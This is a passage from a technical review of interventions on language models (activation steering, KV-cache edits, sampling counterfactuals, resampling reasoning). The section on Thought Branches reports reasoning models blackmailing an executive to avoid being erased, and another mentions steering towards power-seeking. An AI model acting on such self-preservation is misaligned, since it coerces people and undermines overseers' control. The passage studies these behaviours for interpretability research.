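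The recursion leaves out MLPs, normalisation and shifts in attention. It also assumes that effects scale with the strength of the vector, which Hewitt's counterexamples show isn't always true. A real model could therefore amplify the change more than the recursion predicts, or dampen it. The recursion also excludes the effect steering can have on later tokens by changing which words the model samples.

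### Coherence over several turns of dialogue

Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Activation Steering*, call the stored changes KV-cache contamination. They steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards personas in long conversations. Steering that looked strong in a single turn made answers less coherent as the conversation went on. Coherence stayed stable under the same protocol when they set the persona with only a prompt, so conversation length alone does not explain the decline.

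An alternative, Gated Cropped Attention-Delta steering (GCAD), measures what a system prompt contributes to the output of the attention layers and uses this as the steering signal, with a gate that sets the strength for each token. Average coherence drift was −18.6 with standard steering and −1.9 with GCAD. At the tenth turn, trait expression was 78.0% with standard steering and 93.1% with GCAD.

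This is good evidence that GCAD works better on this model, but weaker evidence about why. Kang, Liu and colleagues conclude that standard steering is applied at the wrong site. But adding a vector to the attention outputs is the same as adding it to the residual stream just before the MLP, so the layers above store changed keys and values with GCAD too. GCAD also takes its signal from a different source, makes smaller changes and varies them by token, and any of these differences could explain the improvement.

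The persona prompt also changes the keys and values of every later token, but without the loss of coherence, so a changed cache is not harmful in itself. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the cache from the effect of the text, since a steered model's own answers remain in its context at every later turn.

Other results suggest that steering fewer tokens does less damage. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) compares short interventions with steering throughout the response, on four models and five tasks. The short interventions, sometimes at a single token, often preserved more of the model's general ability for a similar change in behaviour. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* proposes training vectors for use only on the prompt, because steering the full sequence can reduce quality at any strength.

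Steering one token can replace steering many because an attention head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors. If three positions each have an attention weight of 0.1, adding three times a steering vector to one value has the same effect as adding the vector once to all three. But this holds only for that head and query, since other heads and later tokens may weight the three positions differently.

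### Editing the cache once after prefill

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, leave the residual stream alone and edit stored keys and values once, before the model starts its answer. They wanted small models to reason step by step. For the steering vectors, they wrote pairs of prompts with solved examples, one version with the reasoning and one with only the final answers. They recorded the keys and values at the last token of each prompt and averaged the differences. After prefill, they added the result to the cache at a single position, in every layer:

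$$k_s \to k_s + c_k\, \Delta k, \qquad v_s \to v_s + c_v\, \Delta v .$$

The experiments covered six models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters and four benchmarks: science questions (ARC-Challenge), general knowledge (CommonsenseQA), physical common sense (PIQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K). For each alternative, the table shows how many of the six models scored higher with cache steering when the program always chose the most likely token.

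| Benchmark | No intervention | Prompt to think step by step | Residual-stream steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| PIQA | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| GSM8K | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Most gains were a few percentage points or less, and they were least consistent on mathematics, where one would expect step-by-step reasoning to help most. With random sampling, the edit slightly lowered GSM8K scores for five of the six models. The effect on style was much larger. With the edit, Llama-3.1-8B wrote an average of 297 tokens per answer, compared with 156 without it and 175 with the prompt. In Llama-3.1-70B, cache steering raised accuracy on a subset of harder mathematics problems from 66.2% to 73.6%, while the prompt lowered it to 62.7%.

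The effect of cache steering can build up across layers and tokens, although Belitsky and colleagues argue that it avoids amplification because the edited entries stay fixed. The entries do stay fixed, but a new token that attends to one in layer 1 carries the effect into layer 2, where it attends to another. The model then caches the token's own changed keys and values, which later tokens can attend to. However, the vector is added only once, and the edited position usually receives a smaller share of attention as the text grows.

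The stability they report is still useful in practice. On ARC-Challenge with Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy stayed within a few points over a wide range of strengths. The edit also added almost no time per token, whereas residual-stream steering raised the time per token from about 10 milliseconds to about 15.

### Why late-layer steering seems to cancel at each step

The cancellation that led Sun and colleagues to study the cache seems to contradict the idea that steering accumulates. At each step, they measured how far the nurse's internal state was from Priya's and added a correction towards Priya at layer 24 or 28 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers. They then compared two changes,

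$$\Delta_{\text{forced}} = h_t^{\text{post}} - h_t^{\text{pre}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{model}} = h_{t+1}^{\text{pre}} - h_t^{\text{post}},$$

where "pre" and "post" mean before and after the correction at that layer. They call the ratio of the two lengths, $R = \lVert\Delta_{\text{model}}\rVert / \lVert\Delta_{\text{forced}}\rVert$, the reset ratio. In the three settings with strong corrections, $R$ was between 0.98 and 1.00, and the second change pointed away from Priya at every step. Sun and colleagues interpret this as the model restoring its own state.

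But the two states in $\Delta_{\text{model}}$ belong to different tokens. The next token starts from its own embedding, and the entries it reads up to the injection layer are all unsteered. The earlier correction can't reach $h_{t+1}^{\text{pre}}$ through the cache, so the model has nothing to undo there. If $n = h_{t+1}^{\text{pre}} - h_t^{\text{pre}}$ is the difference between the two tokens before steering, then

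$$\Delta_{\text{model}} = n - \Delta_{\text{forced}} .$$

When the correction is much larger than $n$, the ratio must be close to 1 and the direction almost exactly opposite, whatever the model does.

We can test this with Sun and colleagues' figures. With a weak correction of 4.0 units, they measured a ratio of 1.64. If $n$ is perpendicular to the correction, then $R^2 = 1 + \lVert n\rVert^2/\lVert\Delta_{\text{forced}}\rVert^2$, so $n$ has a length of about 5.2. For their strongest correction at layer 28, 35.5 units, the same $n$ would give a ratio of 1.01 and a cosine of −0.99. They measured a ratio of 0.98 and, in one run they examined in detail, an average cosine of −0.98. The ratio also stayed at 1.00 when they let the model attend only to the system prompt, so that it couldn't read earlier steered tokens. These results can be explained without a restoring force.

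They therefore don't conflict with accumulation, which happens in the layers above the injection. The recursion also predicts that each token reaches the injection layer unchanged by the cache. Sun and colleagues chose late layers, so changes can build up over only four or eight layers. With the values in the table above, four layers amplify the vector by at most 46%. To look for accumulation, they would have to feed the same tokens to two runs, one with a cache from steered steps and one without, and compare the states near the top of the model.

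Steering at a late layer can also affect the output, because it acts again at every generation step. In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues added a constant vector at layer 28. At strength 2 the model wrote fluent text in the style of Priya, one of three target personas, and at strength 4 it repeated itself. The pilot had one sample per strength for each persona, so it shows only that such steering can work.

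### What keys and values each change

A change to a stored value affects only that position's contribution to a head's output. A change to a stored key also changes the attention weights of all the other positions, as attention knockout does. Suppose a head can attend to an instruction and to one other token, whose attention score is 0. The table shows the factor by which the head multiplies each value when the experimenter doubles the instruction's key or value.

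| Change | Instruction's score is 1: instruction, other | Instruction's score is −1: instruction, other |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.27, 0.73 |
| Key doubled | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.12, 0.88 |
| Value doubled | 1.46, 0.27 | 0.54, 0.73 |

Doubling the value strengthens the instruction in both cases and doesn't affect the other token. Doubling the key strengthens the instruction if its score was positive and weakens it if the score was negative.

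In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, Kang and Kim (2026) multiply the keys of instruction tokens by 100. At each step, they accept the steered model's most likely token only if the unsteered model assigns it at least half the probability of its own most likely token. Otherwise they steer fewer layers. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the method raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 77.5% to 81.8%. Scaling the keys of random prompt tokens gave 79.2%, so part of the gain didn't depend on targeting the instruction tokens.

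Kang and Kim found that scaling values also helped, but less than scaling keys at every factor they tried. They don't explain why. One possible reason, based on the table, is that after any change to the keys, the head's output is still a weighted average of ordinary values, whereas multiplying the values can produce outputs of a size that later layers don't normally receive. Factors between 10 and 100,000 worked about equally well because once a head puts nearly all its attention weight on one token, a larger factor has no further effect.

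Values can be the better target when the experimenter chooses the heads. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used prompts in which the user contradicts the system prompt, for example by asking for French when the system prompt requires English. They estimated how much each instruction contributed to the first answer token through each head. In heads where the user's instruction dominated, they enlarged the cached values of the system prompt's instruction and shrank those of the user's. In one set of prompts, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt 6.6% of the time without the edit and 85.6% with it. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt instead raised the rate only to 10.8%.

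Zeng and colleagues weakened a competing instruction in selected heads, while Kang and Kim emphasised a single instruction in whole layers, so their results don't contradict each other.

### The obstacle of rotary position encoding

Adding a vector to keys is harder than scaling them because stored keys, unlike stored values, include the rotation that encodes position. Suppose two tokens have the same key, $(1, 0)$, before rotation. The first token's position leaves its key unchanged, while the second's rotates its key by 90 degrees to $(0, 1)$. The difference between the keys should be zero, but subtracting the stored keys gives $(1, -1)$, which reflects only position. Scaling avoids this problem because multiplying a key by 100 gives the same result before or after rotation.

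Pustovit (2026), in *Knowledge Packs*, had this problem when he tried to make models write more careful code. He took the difference between the caches of good and bad code examples and added it to a new cache. When he changed both keys and values, only 27% of outputs were coherent, which he attributes to the rotation. Changing only the values kept all outputs coherent and raised scores for defensive programming, on a scale from 0 to 9, from 0.60 to 1.93 for Qwen3-8B and from 1.47 to 2.47 for Llama-3.1-8B. Putting the examples in the prompt as text worked better, with scores of 3.67 and 3.80.

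In Qwen, steering the values of the middle third of the layers had the full effect, and steering the last third had almost none. Sun and colleagues similarly found that persona transplants worked best in the middle layers. The side effects depended on strength. When Pustovit also stored facts in the cache and steered Qwen towards a formal style, accuracy on questions about the facts stayed at about 73% up to a strength of 0.7, but fell to 40.5% at 2.0, the strength that worked best for steering code.

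Belitsky and colleagues did add vectors to keys successfully, but with a much smaller coefficient than for values. On Llama-3.2-1B, the best coefficient was 0.3 for keys and about 6 for values, and leaving the keys unchanged made little difference to accuracy. One could also undo the rotation before subtracting two keys, so Pustovit's failure shows a problem with adding rotated keys rather than with steering through keys in general.

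### Steering without moving attention away from the prompt

Steering can also damage an answer at the very first step, before anything has accumulated. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied this by adding a vector $r$ to the queries, which the model doesn't store. With strength $\lambda$, the score of position $j$ changes by $\lambda\, r \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. The softmax ignores a change that is equal for all positions, so only differences between keys matter:

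$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\; r \cdot (k_j - k_i) .$$

In Luo and colleagues' tests, a few tokens usually received 80% of a head's attention, and steering often moved attention from these tokens to the rest. When they steered a model towards power-seeking and gave it a mathematics problem, it wrote that the price of a pizza was missing, although the price was in the prompt.

Removing every direction in which keys differ would prevent such shifts, but it would also stop the steering, because a query can act only by shifting attention. Luo and colleagues therefore remove only the directions that best separate the important tokens from the rest, and only in the 20% of heads most at risk. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Another model scored its corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) from 1 to 4.

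| Steering | Corrigibility | TruthfulQA | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.94 | 46.1 | 66.3 | 75.2 |
| Residual stream | 2.79 | 76.8 | 25.0 | 14.0 |
| Queries | 3.22 | 66.1 | 34.2 | 22.5 |
| Queries, harmful directions removed | 3.19 | 65.9 | 65.0 | 66.6 |

The steering scores hardly changed, but most of the lost ability came back. For query steering, this is strong evidence that the damage came mainly from a specific shift in attention. The losses look large partly because Luo and colleagues chose the strength that maximised each steering score.

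Their explanation may also apply to the residual stream, because a change there affects queries, keys, values and MLPs together, but they did not test this. It is plausible because refusal steering kept most of its effect when Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha froze the attention scores. Some of the attention shifts from residual-stream steering may therefore be unnecessary side effects.

### Removing a subspace only during decoding

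Experimenters usually compute steering vectors from prompts but apply them during generation. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested in *DECODESHARE* whether this mismatch matters. They recorded the residual stream at one layer during decoding for several tasks and looked for directions along which the states varied in every task. They then removed the component along these directions at each decoding step and left prefill unchanged. As controls, they removed other subspaces, matching either the number of dimensions or the average size of the removed component.

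In one comparison at layer 10, they also estimated a shared subspace from the last prompt token and tried both subspaces at both stages. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, over seven question-answering tasks.

| Subspace | Removed during decoding | Removed during prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated from decoding | −19.5 | +0.7 |
| Estimated from prefill | +0.2 | +0.6 |
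| Random | +0.3 | 0.0 |

A subspace can therefore be necessary during decoding even if an experimenter who studies only the end of the prompt would miss it. This subspace's role is less clear. Removing it reduced accuracy to about chance on most tasks, for example from 48.9% to 13.7% on questions with eight options. The model could have lost the information that distinguishes the answers, or something that every computation needs.

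Shao and colleagues then restored the removed component, which brought back every changed answer in all three models they tested. This is guaranteed if both runs process the same tokens, because the cache below the layer is intact and restoring the component recreates the original run. For the same reason, restoring only the rest of the vector had to fail. They ran a more informative test by inserting the component from a different question, which restored answers about as often. A component from another decoding step worked almost as well. These results suggest that the model depends on a fairly constant signal along these directions that does not carry the particular answer. Replacing the component with its average instead of removing it would test this directly.

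There is firmer evidence that vectors meant for use during decoding should be chosen by testing them during decoding. Shao and colleagues ranked 260 candidate vectors by their performance in tests during prefill or during decoding, then compared the rankings with the vectors' usefulness on new decoding tasks. Across the four groups of vectors, the correlation was between 0.59 and 0.77 for tests during decoding and between −0.37 and 0.17 for tests during prefill.

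### From successful steering to the normal mechanism

Successful steering shows that the layers after the change can turn it into the behaviour. Like a successful weight edit, it doesn't show where the unsteered model controls that behaviour. *One Token Can Be Enough* derives conditions under which steering an existing token and adding a new one to the prompt give exactly the same head output. When those conditions hold, nothing after that head can distinguish the two, and neither can someone who sees only the answer. Pustovit notes that no text would produce his steered caches.

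A better starting point is the change that an ordinary instruction makes to the model's internal values. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measures this change by running the model on the same response with and without the instruction and subtracting the values at each token. In Llama-3.2-3B, the effect of an instruction to be sycophantic varied in strength from token to token. Standard steering adds the same vector at every token, so it can produce sycophancy without reproducing the instruction's effect.

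An experimenter can test whether the model normally uses a direction by keeping the instruction, removing its effect along that direction and checking whether the behaviour disappears. Doing this separately for the stored keys and values and for the token being processed would show which of them the behaviour depends on. The behaviour could persist even if the model normally uses the direction, because backup components could compensate for the removal.

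## How the sampling step enters causal claims

Some of the experiments so far measured the probability of a single token, and others measured finished answers. To produce a finished answer, the program repeatedly samples a token and feeds it back to the model. Suppose a patch lowers the probability that an answer begins with "Yes" from 60% to 50%, and the only alternative is "No". The patch may leave nine answers out of ten unchanged, but in the tenth it switches the first token from "Yes" to "No", and the model goes on to write a paragraph in support of "No". We therefore can't infer from the effect on the first token how much the patch changes the rest of the answer.

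### How much one token carries

A sampled token carries little information. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, it can carry at most $\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17$ bits, and only if all tokens are equally likely. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10% carries 0.47 bits on average. The cache of the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier can hold about 2.6 million bits per token at 16 bits per number, though the model may not use all of it.

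A sampled token can affect more of the model's computation than a cache entry can. The token enters at layer 0, so every layer can process it, both at its own position and, through the cache, at all later positions. Later positions can read a cache entry only in the layer it belongs to.

Small effects also add up over a long answer. If a patch has a 1% chance of changing each token, the chance that it changes at least one of 100 tokens is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$. After the first change, the model continues from a different text, which even an unpatched model would continue differently.

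### Separating the cache from the text

Suppose an experimenter steers a model until it has chosen the 20th token of an answer, then stops steering and lets the model write the rest. The steering can affect the rest through the stored keys and values or through the text of the opening 20 tokens. To separate these routes, the experimenter saves one opening written without steering and one written with it, then feeds each to the model twice by teacher forcing, once with steering and once without. All four runs continue without steering.

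In this design, an altered cache is one that the model computed under steering. Its values depend on the text, because the cache always contains entries for the tokens the model has processed. The table gives invented results for the share of continuations that contain a refusal.

| | Original tokens | Altered tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original cache | 10% | 50% |
| Altered cache | 25% | 75% |

Write $Y_{ct}$ for the result with cache $c$ and tokens $t$, where 0 means original and 1 means altered. If we treat the sampled tokens as the mediator, the effects in percentage points are

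$$\begin{aligned}
\text{direct (cache)} &= Y_{10} - Y_{00} = 25 - 10 = 15,\\
\text{indirect (tokens)} &= Y_{01} - Y_{00} = 50 - 10 = 40,\\
\text{interaction} &= Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00} = 75 - 25 - 50 + 10 = 10.
\end{aligned}$$

They add up to the total effect, $75 - 10 = 65$. Sampled openings vary, so a real experiment would have to average over many pairs of them.

Reporting only the share of the effect that goes through the tokens would be misleading, because that share depends on the cache. The altered tokens add 40 percentage points with the original cache (62% of the total effect) and 50 with the altered cache (77%). This interaction between tokens and cache disappears when the effects are measured in odds. The odds are 1/9 with neither altered, 1 with only the tokens altered, 1/3 with only the cache altered, and 3 with both altered. Altering the tokens therefore multiplies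 the odds by 9 with either cache, and altering the cache triples them with either set of tokens.

Experimenters often test only some of the combinations of cache and tokens. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues kept the tokens identical and changed the cache, which gives the direct effect. Sun and colleagues tried to make the same comparison with their identical-token control. In Loos and Eberle's largest transplant, the cache and the generated tokens could both change.

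### What teacher forcing and greedy decoding hide

Teacher forcing fixes the tokens, so an intervention can't affect later steps by changing what the model writes. A null result therefore doesn't show that the behaviour would stay the same in free generation. In Li's experiments, for example, refreshing a field in the cache changed Qwen3-8B's decision only when the model could write new reasoning first. The forced text may also be text that the altered model would rarely write. If steering makes a model write French and the experimenter feeds it an English answer, the result describes how a French-steered model processes English.

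Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, removes the randomness, but both routes remain. It also turns probabilities into all-or-nothing choices. In the next table, again with invented numbers, the model begins its answer with either a question or a statement.

| Probability of a question, before and after steering | Effect under random sampling | Effect under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
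| 45%, 55% | 10 points more questions | From never to always |
| 5%, 45% | 40 points more questions | None |

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, steered Llama-3.3-70B under greedy decoding to find out what makes it ask for clarification instead of answering. The prompts were 100 everyday requests that conflict mildly with the values models are usually trained on, and a panel of six models labelled the responses. In the original evaluation, Llama asked for clarification on 42 of the 100 prompts. Using half of the prompts, Jalal-Kamali computed the average residual vector at layer 40 just before responses that asked for clarification, minus the average just before all other responses. Jalal-Kamali then added this direction at every token position on the other half. The typical residual vector at that layer has a length of 12.1.

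| Strength | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses asking for clarification | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The run at strength zero is an important control because the original responses were generated on a hosting company's servers with its default sampling settings. Switching to local software and greedy decoding could have changed the behaviour without any steering, but 48 of 50 unmodified local responses received the same label as the originals.

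Jalal-Kamali then removed the direction from the residual stream at all 80 layers. Requests for clarification fell from 21 to 9 of 50 prompts, and from 23 to 5 when the two halves of the data swapped roles. Removing a random direction changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 responses, but requests for clarification only fell from 21 to 19 in one half and stayed at 23 in the other. Counting changed responses would have shown a large effect from removing a random direction, so researchers have to measure the behaviour itself.

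The experiment is good evidence that the direction affects the behaviour, but it measures the total effect of steering. Jalal-Kamali correctly points out that under greedy decoding, any difference between outputs is due to the strength of the vector, but some of that difference may come through the text the model has already generated. For example, if steering makes the model begin with "Before I write this", the unsteered model might also ask a question when given that opening. The 86% figure means that 43 of 50 prompts gave such a response once, so it doesn't measure how likely the response is on any one prompt under random sampling.

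### Sampling as logits plus noise

Random sampling makes single texts hard to compare. If a model gives "Rome", "Paris" and "Milan" the logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Two independent runs choose different tokens 49% of the time, even without an intervention. To find out what an intervention would have changed in one answer, an experimenter has to keep the randomness fixed.

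The Gumbel-max model does this by treating the choice as a fixed rule applied to the logits and some random noise:

$$x = \arg\max_i\,(z_i + g_i), \qquad P(g_i \le s) = \exp(-e^{-s}).$$

Each token has its own independent noise value $g_i$, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, and the token with the highest sum wins. This reproduces the softmax probabilities exactly. To see why, multiply the density for token $i$ having the score $s$ by the probability that all other scores are lower, then integrate over $s$:

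$$P(x = i) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{z_i - s} \exp\Big(-e^{-s}\sum_j e^{z_j}\Big)\,ds = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

Now suppose a patch raises the logit of "Paris" from 1 to 2, and keep the noise fixed.

| Token | Noise | Logit and score before | Logit and score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 0.3 | 2, 2.3 | 2, 2.3 |
| Paris | 0.9 | 1, 1.9 | 2, 2.9 |
| Milan | −0.2 | 0, −0.2 | 0, −0.2 |

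The model sampled "Rome", but with the patch and the same sampling noise, it would have sampled "Paris". If the patch had raised the logit for "Paris" by only 0.2, the model would still have sampled "Rome". Across all noise values for which the unpatched model samples "Rome", the patch changes the sampled token 29.6% of the time.

### Why the noise model matters

A program can also sample by placing the tokens end to end between 0 and 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and choosing the token on which a random number falls. In the order Paris, Rome, Milan, 0.92 falls on "Milan" before the patch and on "Rome" after it, although the patch raised only "Paris". In the order Rome, Paris, Milan, 0.92 falls on "Milan" before the patch and on "Paris" after it. The order does not affect the probabilities, before or after the patch, so comparing output frequencies cannot show which counterfactual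 is right.

The Gumbel-max model rules out the odd change from "Milan" to "Rome" because it has counterfactual stability: another token can replace the original choice only if the intervention raised that token's probability relative to the original's. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) also argue for this model in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. If a model adds independent noise from one distribution to each logit and chooses the token with the largest result, and there are more than two tokens, only Gumbel noise produces the softmax probabilities. But they acknowledge that a model need not choose this way, and that other noise models also have counterfactual stability. Unless the program actually samples with Gumbel noise, the 29.6% depends partly on an assumption about the sampler.

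*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by building the Gumbel-max rule into the sampler. The sampler saves the state of the random number generator at every position, so it can reuse the noise exactly. Restarting from the same random seed wouldn't be enough, because the edited text may have a different number of tokens, which would shift the random numbers to the wrong positions.

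In one experiment, Llama 3 8B and Ministral-8B answered 2,000 prompts, then regenerated the rest of each answer after one token was changed. With the Gumbel-max rule, the new text was closer to the original when sampling reused the same noise than when it used fresh noise. In Llama, reusing the noise also kept the text closer when sampling used one random number per token, but not as close as with the Gumbel-max rule.

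Even with fixed sampling noise, a small edit could change the outcome. In a story generated by Llama, Captain Lyra finds a magic island and loses everything. When Chatzi and colleagues renamed her Maeve, the story began with almost the same words but ended with her lost love returning. Because the noise was the same, the name must have caused the change, though one story can't show how often this happens.

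Chatzi and colleagues also used the method to separate direct from total effects within a text. They had Llama invent census records and then changed a person's sex. To measure the direct effect on income, they kept the attributes listed between sex and income, such as occupation. To measure the total effect, they let the model write those attributes again. The total effect varied more between people. Men and women in the original records had the same median income, so comparing the medians would have missed the effect.

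### Side effects of editing a model

Ravfogel and colleagues apply the idea to texts whose noise nobody saved. For each position, they draw noise values that are consistent with the token the model chose:

1. draw the winning score from a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$;
2. draw the scores of all other tokens, with the winning score as an upper limit;
3. subtract the logits to get the noise.

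The method recovers sampling noise that fits the original text, then runs the altered model with that noise. Many noise values fit the same text, so the method gives a range of counterfactual texts rather than one. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses noise recovered this way to control how closely a new text resembles a reference text.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested weight edits, steering and instruction tuning on GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B. The original model continued the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences, which should rarely be related to the intervention. The most precise interventions were two weight edits, one that changed the Louvre's location in the model to Rome and one that changed koalas' to New Zealand, but they still changed the text by 10–15% in edit distance. Other interventions, including instruction tuning and steering towards honesty, changed it more.

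Edit distance probably exaggerates these side effects. The noise is tied to position, so if the altered model inserts one extra token, every later token is sampled with noise unrelated to the noise behind the original choice. From there on, the two texts can diverge as if the noise were fresh.

A second test used 75 sentences about the Louvre in Paris. After the edit, 54.6% of the counterfactual sentences placed the museum in Rome and 45.4% still placed it in Paris. Other details also changed. For example, a sentence in which Bernard le Gendre founded the Louvre in Paris in 1308 became one in which Pope Hadrian founded it in Rome in 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute such changes to side effects of the edit or to associations the model already had. Feeding "The Louvre was established in the city of Rome" to the unedited model, with the same noise, could help distinguish these explanations.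 If the unedited model also writes about a pope, the new detail can come from the word "Rome" without any damage to the weights.

### Resampling a reasoning text

The token route matters most in reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before they answer. An old way to test a reasoning step is to stop the model after it and force an answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, compare this with resampling. For a sentence $S$, they generate 100 continuations that include it and 100 that start just before it, where the model writes another sentence $T$ instead. They keep only the cases in which $T$ differs in meaning from $S$ and calculate

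$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\ \|\ p(A)\,\big],$$

where $A$ and $A'$ are the final answers with $S$ and without it. Bigelow and others had earlier resampled at single tokens in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), which Bogdan and colleagues cite.

"Thought Anchors" compares two ways to measure how much a sentence in a model's reasoning affects the final answer. One forces the model to answer right after the sentence, and the other resamples the rest of the reasoning from that point. The paper applies both to 20 solutions of 10 hard mathematics problems by a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Calculations seemed to matter most with forced answers, while sentences that make a plan or express doubt about an earlier step seemed to matter most with resampling. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number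 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four bits to get 20, and the chance of a correct final answer under resampling falls. The chance rises sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposes converting the number to decimal, because the conversion leads to the right answer of 19. Forcing an answer right after sentence 13 doesn't show this rise, since the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

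Resampling measures a sentence's total effect, including its effect through the text the model writes afterwards. To estimate direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues kept the text fixed, blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the predictions for later sentences changed. The two measures agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The researchers treat this as support for both methods. The support is modest, but direct and total effects need not agree closely. The estimates are also noisy, since a share near 50% has a standard error of 5 points with 100 continuations.

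### Handwritten and resampled sentences

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, examine whether researchers can edit a reasoning text by hand instead of sampling new sentences from the model. They used a scenario in which a company plans to erase an AI model, and the model finds emails revealing an executive's affair. Four reasoning models sometimes responded with blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences into the models' reasoning, such as ones expressing doubt or ethical concerns. They wrote some by hand and took others from different models or different runs. For comparison, they had the model itself generate many possible next sentences and picked ones with the intended meaning.

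Handwritten and borrowed sentences changed the rate of blackmail very little, while sentences resampled in context reduced it by up to 100%. Macar and colleagues conclude that artificial edits can understate the causal influence of reasoning.

Handwritten and resampled sentences must differ in wording, content or fit, because without an internal intervention the same words have the same effect whoever wrote them. A resampled sentence of doubt may refer to the particular plan in the model's reasoning, while a handwritten one is more general. The result therefore shows that the effect of "expressing doubt" depends on the sentence used, and that handwritten sentences are poor substitutes for those the model would write. In the blackmail scenario, the local reactions differed less than the outcomes. The model's plan changed immediately after 64.7% of the handwritten sentences and 67.4% of the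 resampled ones.

After a sentence is removed, the model may write the same idea again later, so Macar and colleagues resample repeatedly until the idea no longer appears. Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, usually after one to four attempts. Removing them hardly changed the final decision, while sentences that make a plan had a larger effect on it.

The first result is more convincing. To measure the effect of removing an idea, the researchers select continuations in which it never reappears, which depends on what happens after the edit. A continuation that never mentions a plan to blackmail is unlikely to end in blackmail, even if removing the sentence had no effect. This could inflate the estimated importance of planning sentences.

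### A hint that acts through the text

In another experiment, Macar and colleagues tested the combination of altered tokens and the original cache, one of the four cells in the two-by-two table. They gave the 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They chose 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they also chose a reasoning text that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first part of that text, and sampled 100 continuations.

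The hint is no longer in the prompt or the cache, so it can affect the answer only through the transplanted text. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as more text was transplanted. This suggests that the hint biases many small choices rather than one decisive step. For example, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had a hint.

Some rise was to be expected, because the researchers had selected texts that end at the hinted answer, and almost any argument for B will make B more likely. Texts that reached B without a hint would be a useful control. If the share rises in the same way for those, the gradual rise reflects how reasoning leads to an answer in general, not how a hint works. Testing the remaining condition, with the hint in the prompt but reasoning written without it, would show the hint's direct effect.

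### When the test changes how the model reasons

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found in *Schrödinger's CoT* that an edit can change whether a model uses the step under test. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, 256 additions of three-digit numbers with reasoning in a fixed format. For 111 + 435, the reasoning includes "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". When they changed the second "511" to "611", a model that used this number should have written "641" next. GPT-OSS-20B did so only 21.1% of the time, and otherwise mostly wrote the original result.

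The edit makes the two copies of the number contradict each other, and the model may respond by attending elsewhere, so the result doesn't establish that the written steps have little effect on the answer. To test whether a shift in attention explains the result, Kang and colleagues fixed the attention weights while the model processed the edited text.

| Attention weights | Model follows the edited number |
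|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Taken from other additions with an edit | 14.7% |
| Taken from other additions without an edit | 73.3% |

When the model used the attention pattern from an ordinary run, it mostly used the edited number. The middle row controls for importing attention weights from other problems, so the difference must come from the edit's effect on attention. In this case, the intervention weakened the dependence it was meant to measure.

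The layer of the intervention mattered too. Instead of editing the token, Kang and colleagues patched in its residual vector from a different addition, in which "611" was correct. Patches in layers 5 to 19 mostly made the model follow the new number, while earlier and later patches mostly didn't. The researchers suggest that the early layers check the number against the rest of the text. A patch above those layers shows no sign of a mismatch because its vector comes from a consistent text. A late patch probably fails because attention has already carried the original number to later positions.

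Letting the model continue freely after an edit also makes the answer hard to interpret, because a right answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the edited text. It may have read the error and fixed it. Another model classified all 3,072 continuations after an edit and found that 66.6% explicitly corrected the error and 11.7% followed it to a wrong answer. In the rest, the model reached the right answer by adding a step that cancelled the error or by ignoring its own reasoning.

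When both copies of "511" were changed together, the model followed the edit every time, compared with 9.4% when only the first copy changed. Similarly, the final answer never followed an edit to the last copy of the sum alone, but followed 99.2% of edits to the last two copies. This resembles the toy circuit in which either of two components is enough, so editing one copy at a time greatly understated the effect of the written numbers. Kang and colleagues tested this on simple additions that the model may be able to solve without reasoning, and harder problems could give different results.
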